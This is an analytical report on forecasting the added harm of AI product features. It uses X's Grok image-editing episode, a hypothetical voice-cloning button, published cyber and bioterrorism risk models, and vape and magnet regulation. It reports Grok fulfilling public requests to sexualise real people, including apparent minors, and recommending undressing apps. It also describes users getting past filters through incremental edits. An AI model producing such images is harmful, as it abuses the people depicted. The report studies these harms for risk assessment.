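Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes this correction because the correction assumes that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire, although 91 percent of the observed results were positive. The same model still gives an average of 0.26 among the positive effects. Defaults may also be stronger than most nudges. In a comment on the original collection, published by the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, one researcher calls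 default effects "some of the biggest you will find".

The disagreement between these estimates matters less when an app has many users. Suppose 40 percent of the photo app's users would turn on a setting that lets strangers edit their pictures. If the setting were on by default, the share allowing edits would be about 67 percent based on the 2019 average, or 46 to 51 percent based on the corrected figures. For an app with 20 million users, even the smallest increase would expose more than a million additional people.

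Unlike the people in these studies, the people in the photographs could not decline when X introduced its image editing.

### From a hidden menu to public replies

Tools for undressing people in photographs were an established business by then. Fortune (2023) reported that 24 million people visited such websites in September 2023 and that some charged $9.99 a month. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025.

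Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns X. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) notes that, by April 2025 at the latest, users of X's mobile app could already press and hold a picture, open a menu and have Grok edit it. Around 24 December 2025, X put a visible edit button on pictures on its website, including those that other people had posted. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the feature was on by default and that nobody could opt out.

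Users could also reply to a post, tag Grok and describe the change they wanted, and Grok's account would post the result in the same public thread. Requests to undress people had been increasing throughout December. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that large numbers of complaints began when the button arrived. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the number of requests rose sharply.

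X first restricted the feature on 8 or 9 January 2026, depending on the source. Image generation, previously free with daily limits, now required a paid subscription. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app remained free. By 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and several countries had begun investigations. The European Union opened its own soon afterwards.

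On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. But Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still edit pictures through the button the next day, and the announcement did not mention Grok's own website. In April X introduced a new editor in the window where users write their posts. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* contrasts this with the earlier system, in which anyone could request an edit by replying to someone else's post.

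Musk's defence was that the capability already existed. According to Radio Royal, on 10 January he shared a post stating that "millions" of other apps could put people in bikinis and that "This isn't a new problem, it's a new tool." He also accused his critics of wanting an excuse for censorship.

### How researchers counted the images

In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) produced the first large sample, which contained 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud had one of Google's Gemini models describe each image and checked 100 of them by hand.

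The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to show children in a sexualised way. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts become about 3 million and about 23,000.

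The New York Times made its own count in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper took the total number of posts from an analytics company, ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to identify women and one to identify sexual content, and then reviewed a selection by hand. Its conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

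Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed one day of Grok's output. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star.

The most careful study covers the period after the restrictions. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 that contained a generated image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received it, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them.

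| Count | Dates | What it included | Share of Grok's images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% | Not estimated |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 8,300 |
| Oh | 5–6 Jan | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% | 6,700 |
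| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Fulfilled requests for intimate images of real people | 3% | Not estimated |

The three hourly rates are within a factor of two of one another, which is reassuring given that the methods differ. Random sampling error is small for the CCDH's main estimate, at roughly 30,000 images either way. It is proportionally larger for the images of children, because that estimate is based on only 101 cases. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI tool's mistakes or the difficulty of judging a person's age could add further error.

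The CCDH's definitions matter more. It counted swimwear as sexualised, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that it did not examine users' prompts. The 3 million images therefore include some of people who do not exist and some of people who wanted the picture. The second group was not trivial, since Indicator noticed in January that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own photographs to benefit from the attention. The estimate is good evidence of how many sexualised images Grok posted, but only an upper limit on how many of them showed victims.

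Fontana and colleagues read the requests and found that users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 cases. Excluding those cases lowers the share from 3.05 to 2.94 percent. The stricter definition accounts for an unknown part of the difference between this 3 percent and the CCDH's 65 percent, so comparing the two directly can't establish that the problem shrank by a factor of twenty.

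Oh's figures are also hard to reconcile with those from Conger and colleagues. If 85 percent of that day's images were sexualised, her count implies that Grok was posting about 190,000 images a day, but their total averages about 490,000. Oh may have captured only part of the output. Indicator's January article also misreports her hourly figure of 6,700 as a daily one.

X made all this harder to check. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the company rejected a June 2025 data request from the research group AlgorithmWatch, made under European law for a project on tools of this kind. Outside researchers therefore had to rely on analytics companies and whatever they could collect from public pages.

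### Seventy-nine images an hour

In Oh's comparison of Grok with its rivals, five other leading websites "averaged 79" new undressing images an hour, according to the Bloomberg story in The Star. That is an average over the hours of the day, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it is per site or for all five together. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot both present it as a combined figure, but they were summarising the published result and may have just read it that way.

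If 79 is the combined figure, perhaps the more natural reading, Grok posted about 85 times as many images as the five sites. If it is the average for one site, the five together posted 395 an hour, and Grok posted 17 times as many. A launch review citing the comparison should say "at least 17 times".

Even that ratio compares different kinds of images. Grok's 6,700 includes suggestive pictures of people in bikinis, while the websites' 79 covers undressing images. More importantly, most undressing tools deliver their results to the user in private, where Oh could not count them. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) observed at the time that X was publicly displaying the kind of images many people might be making privately elsewhere.

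The hidden output could be very large. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites offering such tools, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month in total. If one visitor in ten made a single picture a month, the sites would produce 4 million pictures a month, or about 5,600 an hour, which is close to Oh's figure for Grok. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and somebody who visits three sites may count as three visitors. But the calculation shows that Oh's comparison cannot establish that Grok made more of these images than everyone else combined. The comparison does show that Grok put far more of them in public view than the leading sites did.

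Conger and colleagues also compare X with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. This comparison, too, is between the total number of videos hosted on one site and the number of still images produced on another over a period of time. Their broader point, that the episode on X was unusually public and large, is better supported than any particular ratio.

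### Price, ease, display, audience and imitation

In his defence, Musk treats all these tools as interchangeable. To test that, an assessor has to work out which of the feature's properties added harm. The January data provide evidence on some of them.

Price probably mattered most to casual users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that accounts with X's verification badge, which comes with a subscription, made only 22 percent of the images before the restriction to subscribers, so most images went to people who had not paid. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that most undressing tools gave away a few pictures and then charged as little as $1 each, so the main deterrent may have been having to enter payment details on a disreputable website.

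The effect of ease of use is harder to isolate. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the picture in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all four. Bouchaud found that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not need to trick Grok. But the press-and-hold menu had existed for at least eight months before the surge, so the ability to edit a picture inside X did not set it off by itself. The effect of the new button is also uncertain, because the main counts cover pictures that Grok's account posted and may leave out those that people edited with the button and kept private.

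Public display changed what happened to the victims. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend. Two strangers had Grok edit it in public, removing him and putting her in a bikini, then in dental floss. Someone using a private tool could have made the same images, but would have had to decide to publish them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue lists public humiliation as a common motive in the requests and discussions it studied, which suggests that a private tool would not have served users with that motive as well.

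The effect on existing misusers was less predictable. Indicator quotes a member of a Telegram group who complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts and would ruin it for everyone, and who wrote that it "should be done in private groups." At least some experienced misusers regarded the crowd on X as newcomers and a nuisance.

Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of the replies that tagged Grok, for any purpose, were to someone else's post. An altered picture therefore usually appeared where the victim's own followers would see it. Only 6 percent of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. In one thread, a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself as a ballerina. The default setting let anyone else use the feature on her too, and other users replied with sexual and abusive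 requests about her, which Grok fulfilled.

The evidence is clearest for imitation. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold increase. The peak was nearly 600,000 a day, according to a chart caption in The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The button had been available for about a week and the service was already free, so neither explains a jump on that date. Musk's example, press coverage and the sight of other people's requests explain it better. The New Year holiday may also have contributed.

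The data do not allow anyone to divide the harm between imitation and the design, because their effects multiply each other. If Grok had charged for each picture or delivered the results privately, far fewer people could have copied what they saw, so thirteen-fourteenths of the harm cannot be attributed to imitation alone. The sequence does show companies that a week of quiet use after a launch is weak evidence of safety, because one prominent user can multiply the volume overnight.

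### What happened after the restrictions

Conger and colleagues report that the restriction to subscribers significantly reduced the number of images Grok made on X. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. If subscribers kept making as many images as before and nobody else subscribed, the two changes together would have cut the number of such images by more than 95 percent. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the feature's design had a large effect on how many were made.

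The effects of the two measures are hard to separate. The share of revealing images had already fallen before X announced its ban on 14 January, so either the company had quietly added filters or the people who left were more likely to have made such images. Public anger and the threat of prosecution may also have discouraged people, and the fashion might have faded anyway.

Later data support a large fall. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the messages that tagged Grok in late December asked for an image. In the February and March sample, only about 2.5 percent of conversations contained an image. The first figure counts requests and the second counts images produced, so part of the gap is due to refusals, which the restrictions were supposed to cause.

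Fontana and colleagues still found misuse throughout the five weeks they studied, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations and once in slightly more than 6 percent. Users asked for many small changes, such as sheerer fabric, a different pose or a costume, which can get past a filter that looks for requests to remove clothes. Of the 839 users responsible for the confirmed cases, 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of them, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Suspending repeat users' accounts may therefore reduce misuse more than changing the price.

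There is much less evidence on whether the misuse moved elsewhere. The nearest alternatives were Grok's own website and separate app, which still produced sexual images after the January changes. AI Forensics found that material from there was far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. AIgazine cites estimates that visits to Grok's website rose by almost 16 percent from December to January. That is consistent with some displacement, but the site was already growing, and people visit it for many other reasons.

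In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the research company Graphika, Patane found some people on X asking Grok which undressing app was best. Grok named specific services and linked to them. Patane could not tell whether these people wanted a new tool or were advertising one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced 1.3 million visits to undressing sites and apps back to X, but there is no matching figure from before the surge, so it is unclear whether the restrictions increased this traffic.

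A proper test would compare weekly traffic to the same undressing sites from November to February, alongside the number of pictures people made on Grok's own website and app. If these private tools had lost users in early January and regained them after the restrictions, much of the surge would have been displacement. If their use had stayed level, most of the surge would have been new. Outsiders can estimate traffic to the sites, but only xAI can count the pictures made on its own services. It could also check how many of the accounts that lost free access on X appeared on Grok's website or app the following week.

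## Turning the findings into an estimate

Researchers could count Grok's images because X had already launched the feature. Before a launch, reviewers have nothing to count, so they have to forecast from what they know about alternatives, convenience, reach and defaults. Some inputs will be little better than guesses, but they are still worth writing down, because other people can then dispute them one at a time and because many turn out not to matter.

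### The formula

The expected harm from a group of people in one year is the product of four numbers: the number of people in the group (N), the attempts each makes (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (H). Reviewers calculate this with and without the feature, then subtract the second figure from the first. They add the differences for existing misusers, new misusers and incidental harm, then subtract any harm that the feature prevents by drawing people to a guarded tool (G).

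Marginal risk = Σ (N₁ × A₁ × P₁ × H₁ − N₀ × A₀ × P₀ × H₀) − G

The subscript 1 means "with the feature" and 0 means "without it". For new misusers, the second product is zero. For incidental harm, which nobody attempts, A is the number of times a person encounters the feature and P is the chance that an encounter goes wrong. An uplift trial measures only the change in P and sometimes the change in H.

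### A voice-cloning button

A hypothetical messaging app with 50 million users plans to add a button that reads typed text aloud in the voice of anyone who has sent the user a voice message. Fraudsters can already clone voices with other software, so the company argues that the button adds almost no risk. The baseline is the same app without the button.

The users include 2,000 people who already attempt fraud by faking calls for help from their victims' relatives. Each makes 10 attempts a year, and 2.0 percent succeed, which makes 400 frauds a year. The button raises the success rate to 2.2 percent, which makes 440.

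Another 0.02 percent of users, or 10,000 people, attempt fraud once because the button is in front of them. They are inexperienced, and only 1 percent succeed.

The button is on by default for 40 million people. Each year it harms one in 200,000 of them when nobody intends fraud, for example when a grandfather believes a joke made in a cloned voice and sends money.

| Group | Without the button | With the button | Difference |
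|---|---|---|---|
| Existing misusers | 2,000 × 10 × 2.0% = 400 | 2,000 × 10 × 2.2% = 440 | 40 |
| New misusers | 0 | 10,000 × 1 × 1% = 100 | 100 |
| Incidental harm | 0 | 40,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 200 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 740 | 340 |

An estimate that compared only capabilities would include the first 40 cases but omit the other 300. The company's argument is nearly right about the people the company has in mind, but they account for only 12 percent of the increase.

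The example leaves G at zero. Suppose instead that 500 of the existing misusers switch to the button from a program with no safeguards, and that the app's filters stop half of the 100 frauds they would have committed. That prevents 50 frauds, provided the people the filters block do not return to the old program. Reviewers then need to remove those 500 people from the first row to avoid counting them twice, which lowers the increase there from 40 to 30. The total becomes 280.

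### Which unknowns decide the result

Nobody knows the share of new misusers in advance, so a realistic range might run from a tenth of the first guess to ten times that guess.

| Version of the example | Existing misusers | New misusers | Incidental harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 100 | 200 | 340 |
| New misusers are 0.002% of users | 40 | 10 | 200 | 250 |
| New misusers are 0.2% of users | 40 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,240 |
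| Button is off until people turn it on, and 5% of the 40 million do | 40 | 100 | 10 | 150 |
| Success of existing misusers rises to 2.4% | 80 | 100 | 200 | 380 |

Doubling the uplift for existing misusers adds only 40 cases, so a more precise test of how good the cloned voices are would hardly affect the decision. The share of new misusers can change the total almost fivefold. The default setting also has a large effect, but the company chooses it and so doesn't have to research it. The opt-in row may understate the benefit of making the feature opt-in, because fewer people will be tempted to misuse it if they never see the button, though someone already planning a fraud will still find the setting.

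### How published models set a baseline and add AI

Researchers published several quantitative risk models in 2025, mostly about serious crime and terrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. An attacker has to get through every necessary step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each one.

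The researchers estimated a pre-AI baseline from incident reports, police figures and security companies' data, and had a specialist review each model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how they checked this process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

To add the effect of AI, the team asked nine security experts about one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve a given test problem but nothing harder, then estimated what each input would be if attackers had that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them. With ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 such estimates.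 To cover all nine scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate the experts.

In seven of the nine models, the risk with late-2025 AI was above the baseline, but the size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, human experts' estimates of the increase could be more than ten times those of simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their more useful finding is that none of the four inputs was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, so testing only success rates would miss part of the risk in cybercrime as well.

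A launch review can't use these models' estimates unchanged because their baseline is pre-AI, so reviewers would have to subtract what rival products already provide. The models also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although the team expects more people to try as success becomes more likely. For a consumer feature, those additional attempts may account for much of the harm.

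*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six numbers: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti estimates a baseline chance of such an epidemic of 0.15 percent a year, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

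In the AI scenario, a future system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1 to 11 percent and also helps them plan the attack. That gain is larger than the one measured in the laboratory trial of mid-2025. Righetti also doubles the success rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and doubles the share of graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, because people may be more willing to attempt something that is likely to work. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 percent, because on these figures most of the baseline risk comes from the people with doctorates, whose success rate only doubles. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, to 14,000. At about $8.75 million per life, the value the American disaster agency uses,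 the extra deaths amount to roughly $100 billion a year.

This model multiplies ability by willingness. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' success rate rises, to about 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Reviewers will therefore underestimate the risk of a feature that makes misuse both easier and more tempting if they assess the two effects separately and add them.

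Righetti drew the inputs from past cases, interviews and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). Six specialists and five superforecasters then supplied their own low and high values for every input. They saw the model's resulting estimate, could give a different one, and could revise everything after reading one another's reasons. Their median estimates were close to Righetti's, with the annual chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. But they had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had not. The estimates are also very uncertain, with Righetti's own 90 percent range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario running from 1,200 to 305,000.

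A panel for a product launch should probably include forecasters as well as specialists. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did.

### Why the increase should be an absolute number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms and supports this with a comparison of heart attacks and shark attacks. Absolute figures also let a company or regulator compare different kinds of risk in one unit, such as deaths or dollars, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

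A small percentage increase in a common harm can be large in absolute terms. American consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), so a product that raised those losses by 1 percent would cost people another $159 million a year. It is also a mistake to be alarmed by a large percentage increase without checking the baseline. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. That increase of 400 percent, or 1.2 percentage points, means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. This is alarming, but a fivefold rise from a risk of one in a billion would not be.

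Percentages also let the company choose the denominator. The voice-cloning button's 340 cases are an 85 percent increase over the 400 frauds that existing misusers commit. They are also about 0.03 percent of the more than one million complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre received in 2025. If the harm is new, the baseline is zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated.

Relative figures are useful when the baseline is uncertain. Experts may have good reason to think that AI doubles a certain crime without knowing how often it occurs. Murray and colleagues present their main results as multiples of the baseline to compare them across scenarios. A launch decision still requires an absolute number, even if it has to be a range.

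### When cases are not equally bad

Counting the 340 cases equally gives a stolen pension the same weight as a misunderstood joke, but real losses vary widely. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites average British losses of more than £10,000 from CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The average was roughly $144,000 per complaint, although a mention of AI does not prove that AI caused the loss.

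Suppose that in the example an experienced fraudster takes $10,000 from each victim, a beginner takes $1,000, and an accident costs $200. The 40 extra frauds by existing misusers then cost $400,000, the 100 by new misusers $100,000, and the 200 accidents $40,000. Existing misusers cause 12 percent of the extra cases but 74 percent of the extra losses. On these assumptions, the capability comparison would have accounted for most of the losses even though it missed most of the victims, and changing the default would save only $38,000.

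Reviewers should therefore report both cases and losses. Dollar losses also leave out distress, and converting distress into dollars may hide the disagreement that matters. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for systems with several kinds of risk, ranking one system above another only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, evaluators call the two incomparable and say what further tests or assumptions would settle the comparison.

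### Counting benefits against the same baseline

The button could also help people who are losing their voice to an illness keep talking to their families in a voice close to their own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that larger benefits can justify a higher limit on risk, but finds few regulators that have systematically weighed benefits against risks. Shipping regulators are an exception. They borrowed a ratio from aviation that compares benefit, measured by company revenue, with deaths. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because much of their value may never appear in a company's accounts.

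A company should measure benefits against the same baseline as harms. If fraudsters can already clone voices with other software, so can patients. A company that counts only the marginal harm of its voice-cloning button should therefore count only the marginal benefit. If it argues that the button is much easier for patients to use, it has to accept that the button is also much easier for new misusers.

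Weighing each part of the design separately also helps. Turning the button off by default prevents 190 of the 200 accidents and is only a small inconvenience to patients, who have a strong reason to turn it on. British safety law requires a company to reduce risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company that followed this principle would change the default even if 340 cases were within its limit.

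### When the range spans the decision

Suppose the company decided, before making the estimate, to accept no more than 500 extra cases a year. Its best guess of 340 is below the limit, but its range of 250 to 1,240 extends above it.

The number to compare with the limit is the average rather than the best guess, because the average accounts for a small chance of a very bad result. If reviewers give the low and high values a probability of 25 percent each and the middle value 50 percent, the average is about 543 cases, and the button exceeds the limit. Such lopsided ranges are common. In the ransomware scenario, the average of the human experts' estimates was above the 75th percentile of their distribution.

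A wide range does not matter if every value in it leads to the same decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for cyberattacks, with a multiplier for how widely a developer releases a model. Its baseline is $500 billion in yearly damage worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. With public access to a highly capable model, the added harm exceeds the paper's $1 billion benchmark throughout that range. The central figures put that harm at about $67 billion, so restricting access to trusted customers would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to meet the benchmark. If restrictions cut exposure to 3 percent, the added harm would be between roughly $0.4 billion and $4 billion, depending on the baseline, and the estimate could not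 settle whether restricted access meets the benchmark.

When the range does span the limit, reviewers can work backwards to find the value at which the decision changes. The voice-cloning total reaches 500 when there are 26,000 new misusers, or 0.052 percent of users, so the company only needs to know whether more than about one user in 1,900 would try a fraud. This threshold also shows which research is worth paying for. A limited launch might answer the question, but a list experiment with a margin of error of nine percentage points is far too imprecise.

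Redesigning the button may take less work than doing more research. Suppose the company turns the button off by default and makes users read a random sentence aloud, so that they can clone only their own voice. If this stops three-quarters of the new misusers' frauds, the total at the top of the range is 40 + 250 + 10, or 300 cases. The total is then within the limit at every value in the range, so the decision no longer depends on the share of new misusers. Patients who can no longer speak couldn't complete this check, so the company would need another way to prove consent for them.

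If neither research nor redesign settles the matter, the company has to decide whether it would rather risk blocking a harmless feature or launching a harmful one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that estimates inform such decisions but not determine them while they remain this unreliable. An estimate above the limit could, for example, send the decision to the board or trigger further tests. A fixed limit also gives staff a reason to produce a low estimate, and slight optimism about each of the four uncertain inputs per group is enough to do so. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different inputs, so that nobody who wants the launch can adjust them all.

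## Applying product-safety rules

A company that has estimated how much harm its feature would add must still comply with product-safety rules, which differ widely in how they treat existing substitutes. Under the 510(k) route for medical devices, the applicant's main argument is that a similar product is already on the market. Under some other rules, the existence of a similar product weakens the application, and under others it makes no difference. Regulators enforce these rules, while a victim's claim for damages raises separate questions about causation.

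### Smokers who switch and teenagers who start

American tobacco law is the closest match to a legal test of marginal risk. Under a 2009 law, companies need the FDA's permission before they sell a new tobacco product (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). Electronic cigarettes, or vapes, generally count as tobacco products. The FDA must refuse permission unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be appropriate for the protection of public health (Perry, Wesneski and Chapla, *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA's Denial of Applications to Market Flavored*, 2025).

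The FDA applies this standard to the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco. It must consider whether the product makes existing users more or less likely to stop and non-users more or less likely to start. Both are comparisons with what would happen without the product. A smoker who switches to a less harmful vape is like an existing misuser who moves from an unguarded AI tool to a guarded one, while a teenager who takes up nicotine because of the vape is like a new misuser.

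Suppose a company wants to sell a mango-flavoured vape. In its first year, 10,000 smokers would switch to it and 3,000 teenagers would use it as their first nicotine product. Assume for illustration that each switch prevents ten units of harm and each new teenage user suffers two. Compared with a world that has only cigarettes, the vape prevents 100,000 units of harm and causes 6,000. But if tobacco-flavoured vapes are already on sale and 9,800 of those smokers would have switched to one anyway, the mango vape prevents only 2,000 additional units and still causes 6,000.

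The same correction can also help the company. If 2,500 of the teenagers would have started with another equally harmful vape, the mango vape adds only 500 new users and 1,000 units of harm, so its benefits again exceed its harms. Substitutes can therefore count for or against the product, depending on who would have used them.

The tobacco standard concerns health, so the pleasure people take in a flavour does not count as a benefit. By contrast, most AI features exist because people find them useful or enjoyable, and reviewers normally do count that.

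### Flavoured vapes

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured and four menthol vapes but none with a fruit, sweet or dessert flavour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. The agency reasoned that flavours draw young people into nicotine use, so it wanted strong evidence that a sweet-flavoured vape helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one. Under that test, the existing product makes the new one harder to approve, because if both help smokers equally, the sweet flavour adds only the risk to teenagers.

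Two makers of sweet-flavoured liquids challenged the FDA's refusal of their applications, arguing that the agency had changed its evidence requirements after they applied and had not considered the marketing plans it had told applicants to submit. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, decided on 2 April 2025. It held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position, and it sent the question of the marketing plans back to the appeals court to decide whether ignoring them had made any difference. WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), from a legal group that supported the companies, notes that the FDA had refused other manufacturers after reading nearly identical plans.

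Some summaries make the ruling sound broader than it was. The Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C* presents it as endorsing the substance of the FDA's decision, and a headline in Congressional Digest's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) refers to a "federal ban" on flavoured vapes. The FDA had refused applications rather than announced a ban, and the Court decided mainly that the agency had treated these applicants consistently enough.

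In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time, largely because the devices, made by Glas, have an age-verification lock (FDA, 2026). Users must prove their age with a government identity document and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working away from the phone, and the app makes random biometric checks that the registered adult is using it.

The evidence of benefit was weaker. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an agency memo about a three-month study in which smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to quit cigarettes completely. But the study found no statistically significant difference between the fruit flavours and a tobacco-flavoured vape, so Glas did not meet the standard that menthol vapes from Juul and NJOY had met. According to the memo, Glas did not need to show that the fruit flavours helped adults more,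 because the agency expected few young people to use them.

In the mango example, a lock that stopped nine out of ten teenagers would leave 300 new users and 600 units of harm. Only 60 additional smokers would then need to switch to the vape to offset that harm, compared with 600 without the lock. If none switched, the vape would still do more harm than good. The FDA's decision therefore makes sense if it expected almost no teenage use, or if it compared the product with cigarettes rather than with other vapes. A company that relies on a safeguard needs good evidence that it works after launch, and the FDA requires Glas to measure and report whether it does.

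The standard for flavours became less certain in August, when an appeals court overturned FDA decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products. The court held that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). A regulator that wants AI features compared with a particular alternative would be wise to publish that requirement before companies apply.

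### Magnets that returned to the shops

The American rule on small, powerful magnets provides rarer evidence, a record of injuries both while a product was largely off the market and after it returned. The magnets came in sets of small balls or cubes that adults used as desk toys. When a child swallows two or more, they can attract each other through the bowel walls, cutting off the blood supply and making holes. Refrigerator magnets are usually too weak to do this.

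The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began pressing sellers to withdraw the magnet sets in 2012. Its 2014 rule required any magnet in a set to be either too large to swallow or below a strength limit. Under American consumer-product law, the CPSC has to show that a rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk. It also has to make findings on the degree of risk, the public's need for the product, and the rule's effect on the product's usefulness, cost and availability.

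Substitutes affect several of these findings. If a safer toy meets the same need, the public loses little when the dangerous one disappears. If children would swallow equally dangerous magnets from another source, a rule against magnet sets prevents fewer injuries.

In November 2016, in *Zen Magnets v. CPSC*, a federal appeals court set the rule aside because these findings were inadequate, though the court did not find the magnets safe. Many hospital reports did not establish that a swallowed magnet had come from one of the regulated sets, and the CPSC had not properly accounted for a recent fall in injuries. The agency had also given too little attention to the sets' value in education and research.

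The complaint about falling injuries shows how hard it is to choose a baseline once a regulator has begun to act. Injuries may have fallen because the CPSC had already persuaded most sellers to stop selling the product. If so, using the low recent figures to forecast harm without a rule would make the product seem safer than it is.

*Magnet Injuries in Children* (Middelberg, Funk and colleagues, 2021) later examined calls to American poison centres and found 5,738 cases of children exposed to magnets between 2008 and October 2019. The average number of cases a year fell by 33 percent in 2012–2017, when the sets were largely off the market, and rose by 444 percent after they returned. The last two years accounted for 39 percent of all cases.

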